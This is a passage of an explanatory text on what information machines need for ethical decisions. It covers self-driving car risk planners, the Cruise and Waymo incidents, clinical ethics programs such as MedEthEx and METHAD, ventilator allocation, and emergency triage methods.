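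In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared the ethical planner with a "selfish" planner, which accounted only for the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which did not account for risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, both planners that accounted for risk produced lower risks than the standard one for every group. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, while greatly reducing the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

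The simulated accidents supported this result less clearly. Pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar total harm under the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the researchers could not test the responsibility principle.

### How much risk is acceptable?

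The same planner uses an idea from satisficing. A path is fully valid only if its risk is below a maximum acceptable level. If the limit for any one person were 0.015, the car could not pass close to the cyclist, but it could swing wide or stay behind. When no path meets the limit, the planner drops to a lower level of validity, much as a satisficing machine lowers its aspiration level. It then chooses by risk alone and leaves out comfort and journey time.

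The limit doesn't greatly reduce the information needed here, because the planner calculates every path's risk before it chooses. A planner that accepted the first path it found below the limit would use less computing time, but it might miss a safer path that was just as quick.

The limit can't be zero, since all driving carries some risk, but Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose a figure. They point out that speed limits already balance safety against mobility, and suggest starting from how safe human drivers are now, although the public may demand that machines be much safer.

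Showing that a car meets such a standard takes a great deal of driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at about one per million hours. A car with the same rate would have a 37% chance of driving a million hours without a fatal accident. To be 95% confident that its car's rate is no higher, a company would need about three million hours without a fatal accident, or 90 million miles at 30 mph. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, which is enough mileage for such a test. Showing that a car was 1,000 times safer than a person would take 90 billion miles, and changing the software could mean starting again.

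### Keeping a safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye wanted a safety standard that didn't require so much test driving. They turned a driver's legal duty of care into precise rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. A car that follows these rules should never cause an accident, though it may still be in one.

Their rule for following another car assumes a bad case. The car in front brakes hard, and the car behind speeds up until its system reacts and then brakes more gently. The minimum safe distance is

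*d* = *v*_r × *ρ* + ½ × *a* × *ρ*² + (*v*_r + *a* × *ρ*)² / (2 × *b*_r) − *v*_f² / (2 × *b*_f)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is 0.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v*_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s | Measured |
| *v*_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s | Measured |
| *ρ* | Response time of the rear car | 1 s | Tested in advance |
| *a* | Greatest acceleration of the rear car before it responds | 2 m/s² | Set by the designer |
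| *b*_r | Least braking by the rear car after it responds | 4 m/s² | Set by the designer, if the road has enough grip |
| *b*_f | Greatest braking by the front car | 8 m/s² | Assumed |

In the example, the rear car needs 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

The distance rule requires few facts. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes that a car that plans for the worst case doesn't need to estimate what other road users intend. The car can also check each neighbouring vehicle separately and obey the strictest result, so it doesn't have to consider every combination of what those vehicles might do. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification, a method of mathematical proof, to these distance rules.

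The rear car has to assume a value for the front car's braking because it can't know how well that car's brakes work. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance rises to 61.5 metres, and a car following at 56.5 metres could hit it. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would be safest, but it would require a gap of 81.5 metres, which would disrupt traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. The value assumed for the rear car's own braking can also be wrong. If a wet road reduces it from 4 to 3 m/s², the safe distance rises to about 77 metres, so the car must know how slippery the road is.

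The rule also determines how far the sensors must reach. Suppose two cars are driving towards each other, each at 20 m/s and with the same response time, acceleration and braking as the rear car in the example. They need 163 metres between them. A radar with a range of 180 metres can detect the other car in time, but a lidar with a range of 100 metres can't.

### When pulling over is dangerous

When something goes wrong, self-driving cars often use a simple fallback and pull over and stop. Engineers call the resulting state a "minimal risk condition". The fallback works like a heuristic because the car doesn't have to predict the effects of every alternative. But pulling over can do serious harm if the car fails to detect a fact that means it should stay where it is.

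In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, ran over her and stopped. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, calculates from the investigation reports that the robotaxi started moving again about one-twentieth of a second later. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

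Cruise explained that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. The map also failed to show that the car was already in the outermost lane. The software did not detect that a person was under the car, although a side camera showed her legs throughout and a wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground.

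A rule that a car that has hit a person must not move until someone has checked would have needed less information. The software had correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian until 0.3 seconds before the impact, so it had good evidence that she was nearby. Geisslinger and colleagues' harm formula might not have helped, because it estimates injury from an impact, not from dragging someone afterwards. Cruise also had little experience of such cases. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator describes this as its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles of driving.

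Koopman adds that the robotaxi had sped up earlier while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. California law requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to take due care by slowing down or doing whatever else is necessary. To follow a rule of slowing down, the car needed only to detect her. Its prediction was right about its own lane but did not account for the car that was about to hit her in the next one. It could still have avoided touching her if it had started braking as soon as she re-entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact.

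### Too many questions in a power cut

Stopping can also cause trouble when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

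The cars had a suitable rule for dark traffic lights: treat them as four-way stops, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes requested confirmation before going ahead. This created a backlog of requests, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

The cars lacked confirmation that it was safe to proceed and information about the power cut, which would have explained the dark lights. A car can follow the four-way-stop rule without either. A car that compared consequences would have needed to know how long staff would take to answer, since asking may not be worthwhile if the delay is long. For example, if staff can answer 60 requests an hour and 90 arrive each hour, 60 will be waiting after two hours, and the next car will wait an hour.

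The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School pointed out in an analysis that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them might require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Waymo responded to the power cut by giving its cars information about regional outages, so they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights were out.

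### Missed signs and misplaced priorities in 2026

Waymo's recent recalls show that a car can have the right information and still respond badly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that encountered floodwater in April on a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected that the water might be impassable but only slowed and kept going. As a temporary remedy, Waymo used weather information and maps to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood. This relies on forecasts made before the journey instead of the car's assessment of the water when it arrives.

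Other failures may have involved both poor recognition and a poor ranking of dangers. In April and May, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, and seven drove between cones into lanes under construction near San Francisco. The report says the second group failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo changed the software to give construction zones more priority and to slow the car when it detects that it may be in one, so the car now acts on weaker evidence.

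School buses caused a different kind of conflict. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop for these buses, then sometimes drove on while the signals were still showing. It also says that Waymo had designed the cars to avoid getting in the way of buses. A car instructed both to stop for school buses and to keep out of their way needs to know which instruction takes priority.

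Waymo updated the software, but the problem may have continued. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents occurred after Waymo said it had fully installed the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported on 9 November that NHTSA was examining 2,895 Waymo vehicles.

Later that month, California barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* explains that three had driven into restricted construction zones and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes and fail to stay stopped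 when police signalled by hand. A police hand signal overrides the traffic light, so a car that reads the light correctly can still break the rules if it misses the signal.

### Do crash dilemmas matter?

None of these events required a car to choose whom to kill. Braking earlier in Tempe, or staying still in the Cruise case, would have protected the pedestrian without sacrificing anyone else. Better answers to the Moral Machine's dilemmas would not have prevented either accident. This supports the argument in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2020) that such dilemmas are too contrived to guide engineering or policy.

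On the other side, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan argue that the dilemmas appear in the statistics of ordinary driving. A car passing between a lorry and a cyclist has to decide how much room to leave on each side. Suppose moving slightly towards the cyclist raises the cyclist's risk of a crash by one in ten million and lowers the passenger's by the same amount. If a fleet does this a billion times a year, about 100 more cyclists and 100 fewer passengers will be in crashes, even though no car had to choose between two certain deaths.

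Geisslinger and colleagues report that an expert group advising the European Commission took a similar view and treated dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to favour their passengers. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a study by Bonnefon and colleagues that found people want to ride in cars that protect them at all costs.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave open the weights for their planner's principles and hope that road users will reach a consensus on them. A designer who uses the planner therefore has to choose the weights, and the idealised cases that Keeling defends could help with this.

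## What must a machine know to help decide about patients?

A hospital can usually ask its patients what they want, whereas a self-driving car can't ask a pedestrian how much risk she would accept. The facts a machine needs for a medical decision depend on whether the patient can answer, whether other patients need the same treatment and how much time there is.

Much of the AI that hospital staff encounter in 2026 does more routine work. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a fictional nurse whose day combines the experiences of real nurses. In one shift she deals with at least eight kinds of AI, including programs that schedule staff, summarise charts and help to discharge patients. Researchers have also built programs for moral decisions, but several of the best known are prototypes.

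### Should staff challenge a refusal?

If a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, the worker can accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind, but can't force the patient to have the treatment.

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe MedEthEx, a program that gives advice on this choice, in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*. They had already written a utilitarian program, Jeremy, in which the user entered how much pleasure or displeasure each person would get from an action and how likely this was. A "very pleasurable" result scored 2, and "somewhat likely" multiplied that by 0.5, adding 1 to the action's total. They concluded that most ethicists would reject the theory behind Jeremy because it can permit violating one person's rights to benefit others, so they based MedEthEx on several duties that can conflict.

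MedEthEx scores each option on three duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*:

| Duty | Range | Meaning of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) | −2 to +2 | From allowing severe harm to preventing it |
| Doing good (beneficence) | −2 to +2 | From losing a large improvement in quality of life to gaining one |
| Respect for autonomy | −1, +1 or +2 | Trying again; accepting a decision that isn't fully autonomous; accepting one that is |

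The scores allow 18 different cases. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them, using verdicts from a book on medical decisions and from the ethicist on their own team.

| Refusal | Harm at stake | Benefit at stake | Fully autonomous? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, for long-standing religious reasons | Severe | Large | Yes | Accept |
| A drug that would ease a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours | None | Some | No | Accept |
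| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because the patient denies having cancer | Some | Some | No | Try again |
| Safe surgery to remove a facial growth, probably because of depression | None | Large | No | Try again |

The program then searched for general conditions that fitted all four verdicts and never favoured the wrong option. Each condition sets a minimum for the difference between two options' scores on each duty. An option is preferable if it meets any one of the conditions.

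In a new case, a patient refuses a blood thinner because of a false rumour. She will probably suffer some harm without the drug, but taking it won't otherwise improve her life.

| | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Accept | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Difference | +2 | 0 | −2 |

One condition favours an option that is at least 1 point ahead on avoiding harm and no more than 2 points behind on autonomy. Trying again meets it, so the worker should try again. If she had refused for settled religious reasons, accepting her refusal would score +2 on autonomy. Trying again would then be 3 points behind on autonomy and fail this condition. Accepting would meet another condition, which favours any option at least 3 points ahead on autonomy.

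The learned principle also gave the answers that the ethicists expected in the other 14 cases. For all 18, it comes down to three questions:

1. Is the refusal fully autonomous? If so, accept it.
2. If not, will it probably lead to preventable harm? If so, try again.
3. If not, would the treatment greatly improve the patient's life? If so, try again. Otherwise, accept the refusal.

This is a fast-and-frugal tree, but answering its first question takes a lot of information. To be fully autonomous, a patient must understand the illness and the likely results of refusing treatment. The patient's decision must also be sufficiently free of outside pressures, such as a lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fears. The medical record may not contain these facts, so somebody has to talk to the patient.

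Anderson and Anderson used the same principle in EthEl, a system that reminds people to take their medication and decides when to report a refusal. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do, the greatest benefit that taking it could bring, and how many hours it would take for the harm to occur and for the benefit to be lost. Suppose the harm score rises evenly from 0 to 2 over eight hours and the system counts only whole points. EthEl then notifies the doctor after four hours, when the score reaches 1. If the doctor had entered 16 hours by mistake, EthEl would not send the notice until eight hours had passed. For a drug that brings only a small benefit and prevents no harm, it would never report a refusal.

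A more versatile robot needs more scores. In a later design, the Andersons gave an eldercare robot seven duties and six possible actions, such as reminding, warning and recharging, so it needs 42 scores for each situation. Some of these functions now exist in commercial products such as ElliQ, a home robot that can keep track of a user's medications and notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell (Berlinger et al., 2026).

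*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a care machine should instead have a single duty, to satisfice expected welfare. The machine would not need to learn how duties rank, but it would have to forecast welfare, and the forecast might favour pressing a patient whose decision was fully autonomous. The information available for refusals best supports a rule that protects autonomous decisions, followed by the two simple questions about harm and benefit. A machine can go through the questions in order, while a person who knows the patient answers the first.

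### Advice on other clinical dilemmas

Ethics committees also consider cases that don't fit three questions, such as whether to continue a child's chemotherapy against the parents' wishes. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, built METHAD to advise on whether to carry out or continue a treatment in a wide range of cases. It asks for 20 facts, which cover:

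- the patient's present health and what will probably happen without the treatment;
- how much the treatment could lengthen or improve the patient's life, and how likely this is;
- how much harm it could do, and how likely this is;
- the patient's willingness to take risks, and whether a longer life or a better one matters more to him or her;
- the patient's age, ability to make the decision and known wishes.

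METHAD uses a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which every node stands for something people can name, such as "autonomy". Each node multiplies the values it receives by the weights of its connections, adds the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the autonomy node receives 1 because the patient has full decision-making capacity, with a weight of 2, and 1 because the patient is an adult, with a weight of 0.5. The total is 2.5, which a standard S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts to 0.92. If the patient had no decision-making capacity, the total would be 0.5 and the result 0.62. The nodes pass their values on until the values stop changing, and the last node gives a recommendation from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

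To find the weights, METHAD starts with random guesses, keeps those that come closest to the ethicists' verdicts, combines them and makes occasional random changes. Meier and colleagues collected 69 cases from casebooks and used the book's verdict when it gave one. For the others, their own ethicists stated what a clinical ethics committee would most likely decide. They trained the program on two-thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with the cases divided differently.

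| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement with ethicists on test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |
| All cases | 69 | 75% |

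Agreement was 92% on the cases used for training. The gap is unsurprising, because the network has 54 connections and each training set contained only about 46 original cases, plus altered copies. With 69 cases, the overall figure of 75% has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. Agreement is also a crude measure, because scores of 0.45 from METHAD and 0.60 from the ethicists counted as disagreement, while 0.55 and 1.00 counted as agreement.

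If the patient can't decide, METHAD considers any advance directive and gives it more weight the better it fits the situation. It can also use the opinion of a surrogate, someone who decides on the patient's behalf, and gives this more weight the more the surrogate knows about the patient's wishes. If nobody knows what the patient would want, METHAD is supposed to rely only on the expected benefits and harms, which makes it a consequentialist procedure for a single patient.

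The program can't deal in this way with a fact that none of its 20 inputs represents. Meier and colleagues point out that without an input for reduced quality of life, the program would learn to recommend any treatment that a patient accepts and that prolongs life enough, even if it caused excruciating pain.

METHAD also gave too little weight to a fact that it did receive, the patient's refusal. At first, when fully competent patients refused very beneficial treatment, its recommendation to treat them was 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists'. Most of its training cases had paired a large benefit and a small risk with a verdict in favour of treatment. The researchers reduced the error by adding cases in which autonomy decided the outcome. A designer could avoid it entirely by applying a fixed rule about autonomous refusals first and using the learned weights only for the remaining cases.

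METHAD's lead developer writes in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026) that clinical use would require much higher agreement than 75%, and that chatbots, unlike METHAD, often avoid a definite recommendation. For now, he recommends using both for teaching and leaving real decisions to people. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes a test of whether chatbots take account of patients' values, which adds statements such as a preference for quality of life over length of life to otherwise identical cases. The available information supports using a hybrid procedure only as a source of advice.

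### What would a patient who can't decide have wanted?

Patients who are unconscious or have severe dementia may be unable to decide. An advance directive can help, but *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that most people don't write one, and those who do often fail to cover the situation that arises. Hospitals may also fail to record wishes that patients have expressed. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences agreed with the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time.

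When a patient cannot decide, a relative or other surrogate usually has to make the decision the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard, called substituted judgement, into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that staff should act on the answer. A prediction program can help only with the factual question.

Surrogates often wrongly predict what patients would choose. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies that asked patients and their surrogates about the same imagined situations. The surrogates predicted the patients' choices with 68% accuracy. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance, which is too harsh if chance means a coin toss. But if 68% of patients would refuse a certain treatment, someone who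 always predicted refusal would do just as well. Surrogates' own values may also influence them. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports a study in which surrogates' assumptions about life with dementia seemed to affect whether they recommended life-sustaining treatment.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative in 2014, the Patient Preference Predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, the predictor would require large surveys asking people about their backgrounds, health, values and relevant experiences, and what treatment they would want in various situations. A hospital could then enter an incapacitated patient's characteristics and get the probability that a similar person would want the treatment. The hospital would need only a few facts about each patient,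 because the prediction would be based on survey answers from thousands of other people.

A personalised predictor needs much more information about the patient. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends a proposal to train a language model on material written by or about the patient. This might include social media posts, so the patient would give up a good deal of privacy. As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished and tested a detailed prototype of their own.

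Earp and colleagues report that a similar program, tested by other researchers, had an average accuracy of up to 70.6%, which its developers described as equal to or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. That is only slightly higher than 68%, and the two figures come from different people and questions, so they don't show that the program is better.

A program that predicts patients' wishes could still be useful as a second opinion. Suppose a relative is right 68% of the time, the program is right 70.6% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They would agree in about 57% of cases, and when they agreed, they would be right about 84% of the time. In practice their errors probably overlap, since both may miss the same unusual wish, so the benefit would be smaller.

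*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* also cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. If 30% of patients reversed a yes-or-no choice, a program that predicted the original choice with 70.6% accuracy would predict the later one with only 58% accuracy, assuming its errors were unrelated to the changes. Whether this matters depends on whether staff should follow the preferences a patient had when last able to decide, or those the patient would have now.

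Nobody can fully check a prediction about a particular incapacitated patient. If the patient dies, it is too late to ask, and if the patient recovers, the illness may have changed them. Researchers can, however, test a predictor on people who can still decide, ideally shortly before they lose that ability. Earp and colleagues point out that predictions by human surrogates are just as hard to check.

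Some critics object that even an accurate prediction would not respect the patient's autonomy. Suppose 80% of women of a patient's age and religion would refuse a ventilator, and a program therefore predicts that she would too. The prediction may be right, but her own reasons for refusing would have nothing to do with that statistic. Earp and colleagues propose the personalised predictor partly to answer this objection, since it would use her own values and preferences. The philosophers Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who helped to develop the program that has been tested, respond that a language model can't understand the reasoning behind a preference. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on what "understand" means, and that people don't always form preferences by reasoning.

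The objection is strongest against a program that makes the decision by itself. A surrogate who takes a prediction into account can also consider the patient's reasons, and a surrogate's guess isn't the patient's own choice either. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style propose a use that goes further towards meeting the objection. The program would draft an advance directive while the person could still read, correct and approve it. The approved directive would be the person's own decision, and the program would only have saved some of the work.

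Hospitals can also make predictions less necessary by asking patients earlier. AI is already used to find patients who could benefit from palliative care, according to the National Academies' *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care* (2026). But its predictions may not change what doctors do. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, a randomised study using written cases, doctors recommended planning future care with the patient in 81.7% of cases before seeing a program's prediction of mortality risk. Seeing the prediction changed only 1.3% of their recommendations.

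For incapacitated patients, staff can work down a ranked list of procedures according to the information they have, like the list Smith proposes for agents who lack facts. They can follow a clear directive if there is one, and otherwise the best-supported judgement of what the patient would have chosen. If the evidence for that judgement is too weak, they can compare the expected benefits and harms.

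### Who gets the last ventilator?

METHAD considers one patient at a time. Meier and colleagues left out Beauchamp and Childress's fourth principle, justice, because there is no agreement on how to distribute medical resources fairly. They contrast Britain's health service, which gives a large role to quality-adjusted life years, with the American tradition of individual freedom and responsibility. Quality-adjusted life years are length of life multiplied by a quality score, so they depend on comparing different people's welfare.

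When hospitals feared running out of ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic, many American plans for rationing them gave priority to the patients most likely to survive. Many used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores each of six systems from 0 to 4: the lungs, blood clotting, the liver, the circulation, the brain and the kidneys. A higher total, up to 24, indicates more severe illness.

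Doctors designed SOFA to describe how ill a patient is, and it predicted deaths from COVID-19 poorly. Robert Raschke and colleagues tested it in 2021 on 675 patients with COVID-19 pneumonia who needed ventilators in the south-western United States. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a worse score than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1. SOFA's AUC was 0.59, lower than the 0.66 for age alone. In an earlier study of intensive-care patients with suspected infections in Australia and New Zealand, SOFA's AUC was about 0.75.

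To see what these figures mean for allocation, suppose two patients need each available ventilator, half of all patients would survive with one, and nobody would survive without one. Among 100 randomly matched pairs, both patients would survive with a ventilator in about 25 pairs, neither would in about 25, and only one would in about 50. The choice between patients affects the number of survivors only in those 50 pairs.

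| How the hospital chooses | Accuracy (AUC) | Expected survivors from 100 ventilators |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0.50 | 50 |
| SOFA, for COVID-19 pneumonia | 0.59 | 54.5 |
| Age | 0.66 | 58 |
| SOFA, for suspected infections | 0.75 | 62.5 |
| Perfect prediction | 1 | 75 |

In this example, a lottery therefore saves about four or five fewer lives per 100 ventilators than SOFA does. But it gives everyone an equal chance, needs only a list of the patients who qualify, and is hard to manipulate. If survival is all that matters, even a weak score is better than a lottery, but someone who also values equal chances might think the difference small enough to accept.

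Serving patients in order of arrival needs just as little information, and it avoids taking a ventilator from someone already using it. But it favours people who live near a hospital, have transport or fall ill early.

Hospitals can use information about patients to weight a lottery. In 2020 the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center held a weighted lottery for the drug remdesivir. It gave better chances to essential workers and people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods, and lower chances to patients who would probably die within a year from another illness. The center therefore needed each patient's address, occupation and rough prognosis, but not a precise survival score.

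Duties of equal access limit which facts a hospital may use. In April 2020 Alabama withdrew a ventilator plan after complaints to the federal government that it discriminated against people with intellectual disabilities. A 2022 German law let doctors allocate scarce intensive care only by patients' current, short-term chances of survival, and ruled out age, disability and quality of life as criteria. Under such a rule, a hospital with COVID-19 patients could not have used age, even though age predicted death better than the SOFA score did. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court announced in November 2025 that it had struck the law down because the federal parliament had no power to pass it.

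Equal treatment can also require more information. SOFA assesses brain function using the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 to 15 and includes up to 5 points for speech. A fully alert person who can't speak because of a lifelong disability gets 1 of those 5 points and scores 11, which adds 2 points to the SOFA total. Staff can correct this only if they know the patient's usual condition. As with the bank's loans, checking the score for bias requires data on ethnicity. A 2021 study by Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues found that SOFA overestimated the risk of death for Black patients, which could have wrongly lowered their priority.

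A survival score alone doesn't show who would benefit most from treatment. A patient with a 90% chance of surviving with treatment may have an 85% chance without it, while treatment may raise another patient's chance from 10% to 60%. Britain's scheme for allocating livers, which began in 2018, addresses this by predicting survival both with and without a transplant, using 21 facts about the recipient and seven about the donor. But it counts only the next five years, so it ignores the later decades that a young patient could gain. Researchers reported in 2023 that it put younger adults at a disadvantage.

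Newer programs may produce better forecasts. Chen, Justice and Allen (2025), in *Prediction of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Outcomes for Arrest in Surgical Settings*, predicted deaths after 6,405 cardiac arrests around the time of surgery with an AUC of 0.80. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) used language models to estimate how long cancer patients would live, but didn't test whether the estimates were equally good across demographic groups. A hospital would have to check this before using such estimates for allocation.

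Forecasts support ranking patients by expected benefit only when they are accurate for those patients. If a score predicts as poorly as SOFA did for COVID-19 pneumonia, a hospital has good reason to use at most broad priority groups, with a lottery within each. Either way, it needs rules that exclude forbidden criteria.

### Sorting patients in minutes

In an emergency, staff may have to decide before they can collect the facts for a fuller calculation. Lee Green and David Mehr studied such a decision at a Michigan hospital in the 1990s. Doctors there were sending about 90% of patients with severe chest pain to the coronary care unit, including many who did not need it, so the unit was overcrowded.

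The hospital tried the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, which required doctors to look up a patient's symptoms in a table of about 50 probabilities and use a calculator. Green and Mehr (1997) then developed a tree with three questions:

1. Does the patient's electrocardiogram show a change in the ST segment, a part of the heartbeat's electrical trace? If so, send the patient to the coronary care unit.
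2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If not, use an ordinary bed.
3. If it is, does the patient have any one of several other warning signs, such as an earlier heart attack? If so, use the coronary care unit. Otherwise, use an ordinary bed.

The tree sent more of the patients with heart attacks to the unit, and fewer of the others, than either the doctors or the instrument did. The sample was small and came from one hospital, so this is weak evidence that three questions are generally enough.

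Hospitals have since gained a much better cue, a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The European Society of Cardiology's 2023 guideline recommends repeating the test after an hour or two if the electrocardiogram doesn't already show a major heart attack. With one common version of the test, a first result below 12 nanograms per litre and a change of less than 3 in an hour make a heart attack very unlikely. A first result of at least 52, or a change of at least 5, suggests that the patient is having one. Patients in between stay under observation. The procedure is still a short decision tree, but it allows staff to wait when the evidence is unclear.

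Ambulance crews at a disaster have even less time. Under START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which a Californian hospital and fire department developed in the 1980s, crews first send everyone who can walk to an area for minor injuries. They then check each remaining person's breathing, circulation and ability to follow simple commands. They class anyone who takes more than 30 breaths a minute, for instance, as needing immediate treatment, and anyone who still isn't breathing once the airway is open as dead or beyond help.

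START can lead crews to rate patients as more urgent than they are. Christopher Kahn and colleagues (2009) compared its categories with the later outcomes of 148 people after a train crash in California. Crews had put 66 in the right category, 79 in one that was too urgent and three in one that was not urgent enough. Overrating urgency can also lead to deaths, because patients with lesser injuries may take the first ambulances.

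The Sacco Triage Method uses more information than START. It scores breathing, pulse and movement from 0 to 4 each, converts the total to a chance of survival and calculates the order of transport that should save the most people. In a 2013 comparison by Keith Cross and Mark Cicero, which used more than half a million trauma records, the Sacco score predicted deaths more accurately than START and the other methods tested, with an AUC of 0.88. But calculating the best order also requires the number of ambulances and hospital places and the rate at which each patient will get worse, while a crew can use START without this information. Sacco's developers relied on experts' estimates of how fast patients get worse.

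Emergency departments have more time and better records. Most in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index, a decision tree that sorts patients into five levels of urgency. Nurses judge whether the patient needs immediate life-saving treatment, whether the situation is high-risk and how many kinds of tests or treatment the patient will need. The last judgement is a prediction, so this simple tree relies on their experience. Dana Sax and colleagues (2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments. Staff had underestimated the urgency of 3.3% of cases and overestimated it in 28.9%. They gave one of the two most urgent ratings to only 66% of the patients who turned out to need life-stabilising treatment.

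A computer model can help find the patients that the tree misses. In 2018 Scott Levin and colleagues tested one that used vital signs, the main complaint and medical history. Among patients whom nurses had put in the middle level, it identified more than 14,000 who needed a more urgent rating. Of these, 6.2% went on to need critical care or an emergency procedure, compared with 1.7% of the others in that level. The available information therefore supports using a short tree at the scene of a disaster and adding a fuller model as a second check in an emergency department. The model can run while the nurse asks questions, so it need not delay treatment.
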